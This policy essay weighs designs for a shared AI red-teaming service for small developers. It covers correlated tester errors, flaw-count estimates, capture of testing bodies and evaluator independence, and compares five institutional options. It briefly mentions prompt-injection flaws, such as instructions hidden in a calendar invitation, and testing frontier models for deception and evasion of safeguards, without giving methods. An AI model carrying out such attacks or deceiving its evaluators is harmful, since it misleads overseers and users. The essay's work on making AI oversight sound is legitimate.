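Suppose 200 products can be attacked through instructions hidden in a calendar invitation, and any given team has a 30% chance of overlooking this trick. If a different team tests each product and the teams make their mistakes independently, in about 95% of cases between 47 and 73 products will keep the flaw. A single team testing all 200 will either catch the flaw in every product or miss it in every product, so there is a 30% chance that all 200 keep it.

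Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

√( np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

where n is the number of products, p is the chance that each keeps a flaw, and ρ measures how alike the testers' mistakes are, from 0 to 1.

| Testers' mistakes | Average number of flawed products | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
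| Independent (ρ = 0) | 60 | 6.5 |
| Slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | 60 | 30 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 60 | 92 |

In every row, a founder's own product has a 30% chance of keeping a flaw, so she has no reason to care about ρ, but her customers do. If 60 of the 200 homework chatbots turn out to be unsafe, schools can switch to one of the other 140. If all 200 are unsafe, schools have no alternative, and an attacker who finds the trick can use it on every chatbot. The all-or-nothing case also has advantages, because there is a 70% chance that nothing is wrong, and if something is, the same repair may work for everyone.

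A shared service might also be better than the testers it replaced. If it had only a 15% chance of overlooking the trick, the average number of flawed products would fall from 60 to 30, but there would still be a 15% chance that all 200 were flawed. A government would have to decide whether halving the average harm is worth that risk.

Many separate teams would not be fully independent either, because they download the same few free tools and often test products that share a base model. With a single service, testers would be very alike rather than somewhat alike. OpenAI gives "protect against blind spots" as one reason for inviting outsiders to test its models. A large company's own red team and the outsiders can each notice what the other misses, but a four-person start-up would have only the service.

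### What a second team adds

A team that finds 40 flaws in a product can't tell from that number how many it missed. A second team makes an estimate possible, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the second team works without seeing the first team's results and finds 30 flaws, 20 of which the first team also found. It has rediscovered half of the first team's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all the flaws there are. If 30 is half, the total is about 60:

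40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams know of 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20), so about ten remain undiscovered. The second team added ten flaws to the list and made it possible to estimate roughly how many are still missing.

This works only if the second team is no more likely to find the flaws that the first team found than the ones the first team missed. Teams that learned from the same handbook and use the same software break that assumption, because they tend to find the same easy flaws. If they have 28 flaws in common instead of 20, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43, and the teams already know of 42. Only one flaw seems to be left, although the product hasn't changed and may still have 60 or more in total. Flaws that neither team could find, such as those that appear only in a language no tester speaks, don't affect the estimate.

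Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one team concentrates on medical advice and the other on data leaks, they might find only five flaws in common, and the formula would give a total of 240. The teams also have to agree on when two findings are the same flaw.

Two teams from one service would probably be too similar, because they would have had the same training and colleagues. The service should therefore treat its estimate as a minimum. Teams from separate organisations might give a better estimate, if they don't all hire from the same small group of people.

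### Pressure on the testers

Capture means that a testing body changes its work to suit those it tests, answers to or takes money from. It can happen without anyone faking a result. An education ministry that had just bought the homework chatbot for every school might suggest that the service test something else this year. If the service did most of the testing, probably nobody else would test the chatbot.

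The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, shows how exposed a public body can be to political and leadership changes. The Trump administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since.

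Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, and that a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

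There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders can't check results that the centre no longer publishes. The problem is not new, since the report on the 2024 CAMLIS exercise was also withheld. If a government stopped a shared service from publishing, the service's clients would still get their private reports, but the public would not get the warnings about flaws or the figures that let outsiders judge the service.

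Companies can also influence the body that tests them, often by helping it. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a playbook for outside evaluators, which it hopes will inform new standards. Both may be useful, since the centre is short of money and OpenAI knows a great deal about testing its models. But a testing body that got its methods, political support and access to models from the same company would find it hard to publish something the company disliked.

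### One contract, one point of failure

The CVE programme, which assigns shared ID numbers to software flaws, came within about a day of losing its funding in April 2025. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the programme's only federal sponsor. The $57.8 million contract was due to expire on April 16, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. MITRE told The Record that a lapse would stop new CVEs from being added and eventually take the website offline, though old records would stay available elsewhere.

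Within hours of MITRE's public warning, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that a CISA official later blamed a brief delay on an internal review of contracts and said that operations had continued without disruption. The episode still showed that security teams around the world depended on one agency renewing one contract on time.

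The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say that CISA has given the programme a protected budget line, where it used to compete for leftover funds. Yet one source called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number," and MITRE, citing legal protections, has refused to show it even to a member of the programme's board.

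Control has changed less than funding. CISA calls itself a "neutral steward" of the programme, but the security company runZero points out that CISA pays for everything and holds three of the 24 board seats, which already gives it outsized influence. The board mainly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. In the summer of 2026, two members of Congress proposed writing the programme into law, with a new 15-member board to set its policies, but the House Rules Committee did not put their amendment to a vote.

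CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. Experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to show whether quality was improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A month later Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, announced that she was leaving after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). One departure is not a crisis, but a body with few experienced people can lose a lot of knowledge when one of them leaves.

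Since the scare, other organisations have prepared substitutes. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. The European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own database, which still relies on CVE numbers. The agency also now oversees some of the organisations that issue the numbers. More than 530 organisations can issue them, about a fifth of which are in Europe.

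A testing service would be harder to back up than a list of flaws. Anyone can copy the list to another website, and a firm can reserve numbers in advance, but keeping a spare team of testers on standby would be impractical. If the service in the worked example lost 10 of its 30 testers during a funding gap, its capacity would fall from 220 tests a year to about 147, and it would have to compete with richer employers to replace them.

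But much more depends on CVE than would depend on a testing service. Governments and security products everywhere use CVE numbers, so a long interruption would confuse people who had never heard of the programme. If a testing service closed for three months, about 55 products would miss their tests. Some developers would wait, and others would launch untested, as most do today. The damage would be much greater if customers already required the test.

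### One store of flaws and models

Attackers would also have reason to target the service, because its records would describe faults that clients had not yet repaired. At 220 tests a year and ten faults per test, it would record 2,200 faults a year. If clients took 60 days on average to repair each one, about 360 faults (2,200 × 60 / 365) would be unrepaired at any moment. If repairs took six months, about 1,100 would be. The service would also hold test copies of its current clients' products, and perhaps the weights of a few private models.

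Whether keeping records of every client's faults in one service is riskier than spreading them among private firms depends on how much better the service's security is. In an invented example, 22 firms test ten clients each, and each firm has a 5% chance of a break-in every year. Thieves would get 11 clients' faults a year on average, usually ten at a time. If a single service with much better security tested all 220 clients and had a 1% chance of a break-in every year, the average would fall to about two clients a year, but one break-in could expose the faults of all 220.

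The 1% might also be too optimistic, because a list of working attacks on hundreds of email assistants would attract more capable thieves, such as foreign intelligence agencies that have no interest in any one of the start-ups.

Stored tools for attacking ordinary software have leaked before. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that, according to Microsoft, came from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many users had not installed it, and in May the WannaCry malware used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals. The agency had kept its tools to use them, whereas a testing service would report each flaw to the developer. But WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so the service would need to protect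 its records of old flaws too.

Government backing also creates a risk that an intelligence agency in the service's own country might ask to see unfixed flaws, or ask the service to delay telling a developer about one. Founders who suspected this would have good reason to avoid the service, especially if they had customers abroad.

### Power over who reaches the market

A voluntary service has no legal power to stop a launch, but it could block one in practice if buyers of AI products required its reports. If school districts did, a homework chatbot without a report would be almost impossible to sell to schools. Developers still waiting to be tested would be shut out, however good their products were, while a large company could offer schools a report from its own red team.

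Errors would also be harder to correct. At present, a founder who thinks her testers misjudged a model's reply can hire other testers. If customers accepted only the service's reports, she would have to appeal to the same testers she disagrees with. The testers would have a reason to be too strict, because they would be blamed for passing a dangerous product, while few people would hear about a sound product they had delayed.

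Companies and officials already care about who tests AI models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that there is competition in the United States over who will become the recognised evaluators of frontier AI. White House officials and AI executives have discussed non-profits, start-ups and contractors, and Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A government that chose one body to test small developers' models would have to expect the same lobbying, along with pressure to favour companies from its own country.

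### A name that people trust

A public body's name carries more weight than a software company's, so people may read more into its tests and stop making their own checks. Suppose 100 of 200 school products have a serious flaw, and schools catch 50 of these by trying out the products before they buy. If schools stopped doing this and relied on the service, and its tests caught only 40, then 60 flawed products would get through instead of 50.

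| | Schools try out products | Schools stop trying them out |
|---|---|---|
| No service | 50 flawed products reach pupils | 100 |
| With the service | 30 | 60 |

If schools keep up their trials, the service cuts the number of flawed products reaching pupils from 50 to 30. If schools stop because a public body has already done the testing, the number rises to 60, and pupils are worse off than they would be without the service. These figures are assumptions, but any service that people trust too much could have this effect.

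Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how widely people can come to rely on a few testers. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch issued most of the world's ratings of how likely borrowers were to repay. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many pension funds could buy little else. Investors therefore had less reason to examine the mortgages behind a security. In 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's had given its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

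This case involved two of the mechanisms in this section. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the rating agencies, and could take their business to a rival. The agencies' models also gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices. They treated mortgage defaults in different places as more independent than they were, which is the mistake of assuming a low ρ when the real one is high.

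The comparison with credit rating agencies has limits. There were three large agencies, so a monopoly did not cause the bad ratings, and competition for clients may have made them worse. A publicly funded testing service would not have to win clients by being lenient. It would also give developers private reports instead of publishing grades for investors, at least until customers started treating the reports as grades. The comparison is more troubling for anyone who hopes that several testers would solve the problem, because all three agencies were wrong about house prices at the same time.

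Some people want AI testing to play a similar role. According to a Fortune article (2026) arguing for independent verification of frontier AI, verification would become a "trusted signal", like a financial audit, and let insurers start covering the risks. Insurance could reward developers for fixing faults. But if all the insurers relied on one body's tests, a flaw it missed could produce claims from hundreds of their customers in the same month.

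### Do private testers avoid these problems?

Without a shared service, small developers would depend on free tools and private firms, and larger companies have been buying both. OpenAI, for example, now owns Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. When it announced the purchase, OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted those tools. It promised to keep developing the open-source version while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. A start-up that builds on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals may therefore be testing it with OpenAI's software.

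Three of the six commercial red-teaming platforms that the Agent Security Index lists have found buyers. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan are still independent.

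This is less concentrated than a single service would be. None of the three buyers is a frontier developer with a leading model to protect, and Promptfoo's licence lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it without OpenAI. A start-up that distrusts one tool can try another of the 16 on the list. But the best-known free tools now come from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and the UK government, and thousands of developers may miss any problem that these tools don't detect.

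Payment is a bigger problem for private testing. Frontier developers pay many of the firms that test them, as Anthropic did when it hired Trajectory Labs. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) suggests that this arrangement may be awkward. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but its independence is still disputed.

Part of that dispute concerns personal ties. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. AI companies and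 safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 organisations. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell. He thinks the problem lies more in the structure of the field than in any individual's conduct.

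People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to their independence rules, known as AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then went through the rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) and listed what he considers loopholes:

- The rules ask whether evaluators currently work for the company under test or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are hoping to. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide this, but the checklist still recorded no conflict under employment.
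- The rules forbid the company under test to control its evaluator, but do not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The rules would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, and the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control.
- The rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will cost it future access.

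Other fields have simple answers to the first two. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The main American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

The evaluators' defence of their staffing is fairly strong. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years at OpenAI and left partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop AI evaluations, according to TIME. She was also one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Barring everyone with such a past would have excluded some of the people best able to find faults. Disclosing recent jobs and pending offers has a much smaller downside, and METR's own policy already suggests a good test: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the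 assessment materially less.

Future access is harder to deal with, because evaluators have good reasons to want more of it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, inside the company, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but says they got less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI decides how much access to give, so each assessor has access it could lose.

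A shared service would depend much less on any one client. If a start-up disliked its report and never came back, the service would lose one of its 220 tests. But many of the start-ups it tests rent their models from the same few frontier developers, and the service would need their permission to attack the models. If one developer withdrew permission after an embarrassing finding, the service might have to stop testing dozens of products at once.

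## Which designs would keep the access and limit the concentration?

A large testing service can get each frontier developer's permission once and use it for dozens of start-ups, but its size also means that its mistakes or closure would do more harm. A government could get the shared permission without this added risk, because the body that negotiates access doesn't have to employ all the testers.

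Most current proposals are for frontier developers. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, surveys American bills, executive actions and industry plans. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sorts such proposals by type: audits of particular uses, a market of approved assessors, a single testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies.

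Miranda Bogen and her two co-authors warn that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies better than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change what employers do. The city's rules apply only when a tool's score decides the outcome or outweighs other factors, so an employer whose recruiters also read the CVs could conclude that it needed no audit. A shared service that tested only for security flaws would make the same mistake, because the homework chatbot could pass and still explain long division wrongly.

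Bogen told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and a clear division of responsibilities. A private report to a start-up provides none of these unless the contract adds them.

### One public laboratory

In the simplest design, one public laboratory employs the testers and a government grant pays most of the bill. Each client gets its own report, the developer of a rented model hears about flaws in that model, and the laboratory sees everything. No other design makes it easier to notice a flaw that many products share. The worked example of 220 tests a year assumes this design.

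The laboratory would still depend on the frontier developers' goodwill. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in regulation. A law could require frontier developers to let an approved tester attack their models through a client's product, so that a developer could not withdraw permission after an embarrassing finding.

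If the laboratory fails, its clients have no other service to use. A government could instead set up two laboratories, each with half the staff and its own director, that share a record of flaws. If one failed, the other could take on its most urgent cases, though both might lose their funding in the same budget dispute.

### An industry-funded body under government oversight

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the federal government oversees. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power.

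A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and kept up to date. At first, companies would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help the body test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The body could also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, and it might update the tests every quarter. Frontier developers would advise on the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them unpublished so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Once the process had proved effective, frontier-class models would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the US market.

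Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia". The exemption depends on the model rather than the size of the company, so a startup that built a frontier-class model would face the same review as Google. The maker of the homework chatbot would be exempt.

The essay doesn't cover who would see the results or what would happen if the body did its job badly. Critics fault FINRA on the second point. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites the consultancy SLCG, which examined the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG found that at least 13 deserved the label, but FINRA had applied it to none. A lenient AI body would do more harm once its approval became compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory testing, and independent audits of whether companies met the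 standards.

The plan won quick support from technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body, although Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the president against it (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the work a day later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

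The government then dropped out of the plan. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would set standards for pre-release model testing and incident reporting, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce any of this. The current plan therefore keeps the industry's money but lacks the government supervision that was supposed to balance it.

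The White House has pursued a separate agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls.
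- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, which leaves the problem of payment unsolved.

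None of this gets a small developer's products tested. A start-up would benefit if the model it rents became safer, and it could use any old tests that the standards body released. But if six rich companies look for auditors in the same month, auditors may become harder for everyone else to hire. An industry-funded body could serve small developers if its founding rules required it to spend, say, a tenth of its income on testing their products. Start-ups that are exempt from compulsory review could still be allowed to ask for help.

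### Licensed verifiers

A public agency could instead license private testers and let developers choose among them. California has begun to do this. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the state's governor signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

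The idea comes from a campaign by the non-profit Fathom. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the original proposal offered companies some legal immunity if they proved that they met safety standards. The final law gives them much less protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers, including expertise and independence. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing verifiers for reasons such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result.

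The register under AB 1405 is due a year later, by January 1, 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from then on, only registered auditors may assess the controls that companies need to comply with state law. A tester trying to get essays out of a chatbot probably isn't doing that kind of audit.

Small developers get little from either law. The agency only has to consult start-ups "as appropriate". A June version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission with one seat for a business with fewer than 100 workers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026), but lawmakers removed the commission in August. Neither law funds testing, so a four-person start-up would have to pay market rates.

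The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because it sets few minimum qualifications for verifiers. A verifier need not have done a set number of assessments or proved that its methods work, yet customers may trust it because the state has approved it. This matters most to a start-up, which has nobody on staff who can tell a good tester from a bad one. However, OpenAI, a member of the association, supported both laws.

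Licensing spreads the risk well, because clients can move to another verifier if theirs closes or does poor work. But each verifier has to negotiate its own access to rented models, and the law doesn't require verifiers to tell each other about flaws. The email assistant's maker would learn about the forwarding flaw only if its own verifier found it.

### What audits of large companies could lend

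In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that outside auditors check frontier developers' safety and security claims, using deep access to confidential information. They argue that publishing more documents isn't enough, because some details have to stay secret and others take an expert to interpret. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

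Lawmakers have since moved in this direction. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House, would require frontier developers to include outside evaluators in their development work. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports an updated version from November, along with California proposals for independent monitors at AI labs. New York State Senate bill *S. 10373* would give verifiers unredacted copies of documents that large frontier developers publish.

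Most of this would overwhelm a start-up. The homework chatbot's maker has no board committee, no risk report to check and no room for a resident auditor. The levels of assurance are still worth borrowing. The first page of the chatbot's test report could show how long the testers worked, what they could see, which version they tested and when the findings expire. A school would then be less likely to mistake a two-day test using only prompts for a six-week test with access to the filters and logs.

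The point about confidentiality also applies to small products. A head teacher can't judge 40 transcripts of the essay trick, and any pupils who saw them would learn how to do it. She needs a summary from someone who has read the transcripts and doesn't work for the start-up.

### A clearinghouse that assigns testers

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and can easily come to depend on money from the AI companies they assess. A clearinghouse would stop clients from choosing or paying their testers. A start-up would apply to the clearinghouse, which would exclude testers with a conflict of interest, pick a qualified firm or university team at random from the rest, and pay it a fixed rate from a common fund. A grant or a levy could finance the fund. Both the start-up and the clearinghouse would receive the report.

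No AI testing scheme appears to work this way yet, but a similar one has improved pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment there. Some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated by other inspectors. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made all these changes together, so it can't show how much the random assignment achieved. Attacks on a chatbot are also harder to repeat than smoke measurements.

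A clearinghouse would keep the main benefit of one large service, because it could sign one access agreement with each frontier developer for all the testers on its list. It would also see every report and could look for flaws that several products share.

If a tester does poor work, the clearinghouse can stop sending it clients. A captured clearinghouse would be a more serious problem, because its staff could send awkward cases to lenient testers. Publishing how the clearinghouse draws testers' names would make this harder. If the clearinghouse closed, the testers would still exist, but start-ups would have to pay them directly, and most couldn't afford to.

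Companies may resist losing their choice of tester. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities. Congress reduced the plan to a study, and the regulator never set up the board. A start-up that gets a free test has less reason to object than a bank that pays for a rating.

The clearinghouse also needs enough testers to choose from. If only three on its list understand school software and two of them have worked for a competitor, only one is left for the random draw.

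### Shared tools and records, with vouchers

The last design is a public office that does no testing. It maintains free attack software, keeps the record of flaws, and gives small developers vouchers to spend with an approved tester. The tester gives the client a full report. To redeem the voucher, the tester must also send the office a description of each flaw. The office can pass these descriptions on to other testers without naming the client.

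The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. But AI assurance includes much besides red-teaming, so probably far fewer of these companies could attack an email assistant.

The record makes this design promising. In the earlier example, attackers can reach 200 products through a calendar invitation, and any team has a 30% chance of overlooking the trick. If four independent teams test 50 products each and don't share what they find, an average of 60 products keep the flaw. If one team's discovery reaches all the others and they recheck their clients, the flaw survives only when all four teams miss it. The chance of that is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, and the average falls from 60 products to fewer than two.

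Real teams would do worse than this because they make some of the same mistakes. Clients may also ignore the warning. If the warning led to a repair in only half of the products whose own team had missed the flaw, about 31 products would still have it. Even so, several teams that share a record of their findings do much better than several that don't, and they avoid the all-or-nothing risk of relying on a single team.

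With vouchers, a founder who can choose her tester may pick one known for short, friendly reports, a problem that a clearinghouse solves. To reduce this risk, the office could draw three testers at random and let her choose from those.

If one tester fails, clients take their vouchers to another. If the voucher money runs out, the software and old records remain useful, though nobody will add much to them.

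### Safeguards for any of the designs

**Rotating testers** costs little. Someone who has attacked 40 chatbots built on the same model knows that model's weak points but may have stopped looking for new ones. The service could replace one of the two testers each time a client returns, so that the other still remembers the product. Rotation also makes it harder for a founder and a tester to become too friendly, but it won't help with a blind spot that all the testers share.

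**Having a second team repeat a sample of tests** does more. If a new team repeats 22 of 220 tests, chosen at random after the first report is finished, the extra cost is about a tenth of the budget. If 20% of all reports miss a serious fault that the second team would find, the 22 repeats have a 99% chance of catching at least one of those reports. If only 5% do, the chance is 68%.

Judging individual testers this way takes much longer. If 22 firms do ten tests each and the second team repeats one from each firm, a firm that botches two of its ten has only a 20% chance of being caught that year. A licensing agency should therefore check new firms more often, and return quickly to any firm with a bad result. The second team should come from a different organisation if possible.

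**Published methods** let outsiders find mistakes in the tests. Under SB 813, verifiers must send the state a yearly summary of their methods. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain each redaction in any published version and keep the full text for five years. A shared service could adopt the same rule and publish its scoring instructions, retired prompts and yearly totals. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators of frontier developers be largely free to publish their views as long as they protect confidential information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Each start-up's report should stay private, but no minister or donor should be able to block publication of the totals.

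**Appeals** need two stages because clients may dispute either the facts or the testers' judgment. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses clinical AI systems, lets applicants check a draft report for factual errors about the product, its version and the test conditions. Applicants can't change the criteria or control the clinical ratings. A similar check would let a founder point out that the testers used last month's version. If she thinks a sample paragraph is a legitimate answer but the testers counted it as a finished essay, a teacher from outside the service should decide. Her appeal shouldn't delay a warning about a dangerous fault.

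**Mixed funding** protects a service only if the service can survive losing a payer. Client fees might cover about a tenth of the budget, so a laboratory that got the rest from one ministry would be as exposed as CAISI. Funding from a levy and a multi-year grant of similar size would be safer. A reserve large enough to finish all current tests and retests if either source stopped would also make the service safer.

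**Separating help from permission** is the hardest design to maintain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should be tested as aeroplanes are, and that authorities should block those that fail. A body with that power over frontier models should not also be where small developers bring their unfinished chatbots for help. If one organisation must do both, each job needs its own staff and files, and the people who help should not report routine faults to the people who decide.

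The Business Software Alliance warns that companies may feel pressure to buy even voluntary audits because courts can consider them. Clients should agree not to use their private reports in advertising, so that these don't become a requirement too. A school that wants a verdict can commission a separate test from another team.

Confidentiality needs one exception. If a companion app encourages users to harm themselves and its maker refuses to act, the service should be able to warn the responsible regulator after a short, fixed period. The service should tell founders this before they apply. Some will stay away, but without the exception, a public body could know about a danger to users and be bound to keep it secret.

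### The five designs side by side

A clearinghouse with a shared record comes closest to keeping the access while limiting the concentration, if there are enough competent testers. If there are too few, a small public laboratory could do the first tests and train people who later work for other organisations. The table is based on the assumption that each design serves small developers, although the Hassabis plan and the California laws were not written to do so.

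| Design | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the findings | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single public laboratory | Its own staff | Mostly government | Client, laboratory and the rented model's developer | Testing stops for everyone |
| Industry-funded body with government oversight | Its staff and outside auditors | Mostly large AI companies | Client, the body and perhaps its overseer | Lenient tests gain official approval |
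| Licensed verifiers | Competing private firms | Client | Client and its verifier | Clients switch firms, but a weak licence misleads them all |
| Clearinghouse | Assigned firms and university teams | Common fund | Client, tester and clearinghouse | Testers remain, but poor clients can't pay them |
| Shared tools and records, with vouchers | Approved firm that the client picks | Government, through vouchers | Client and tester, with anonymous flaw reports for other testers | Tools and old records remain, but subsidised tests stop |
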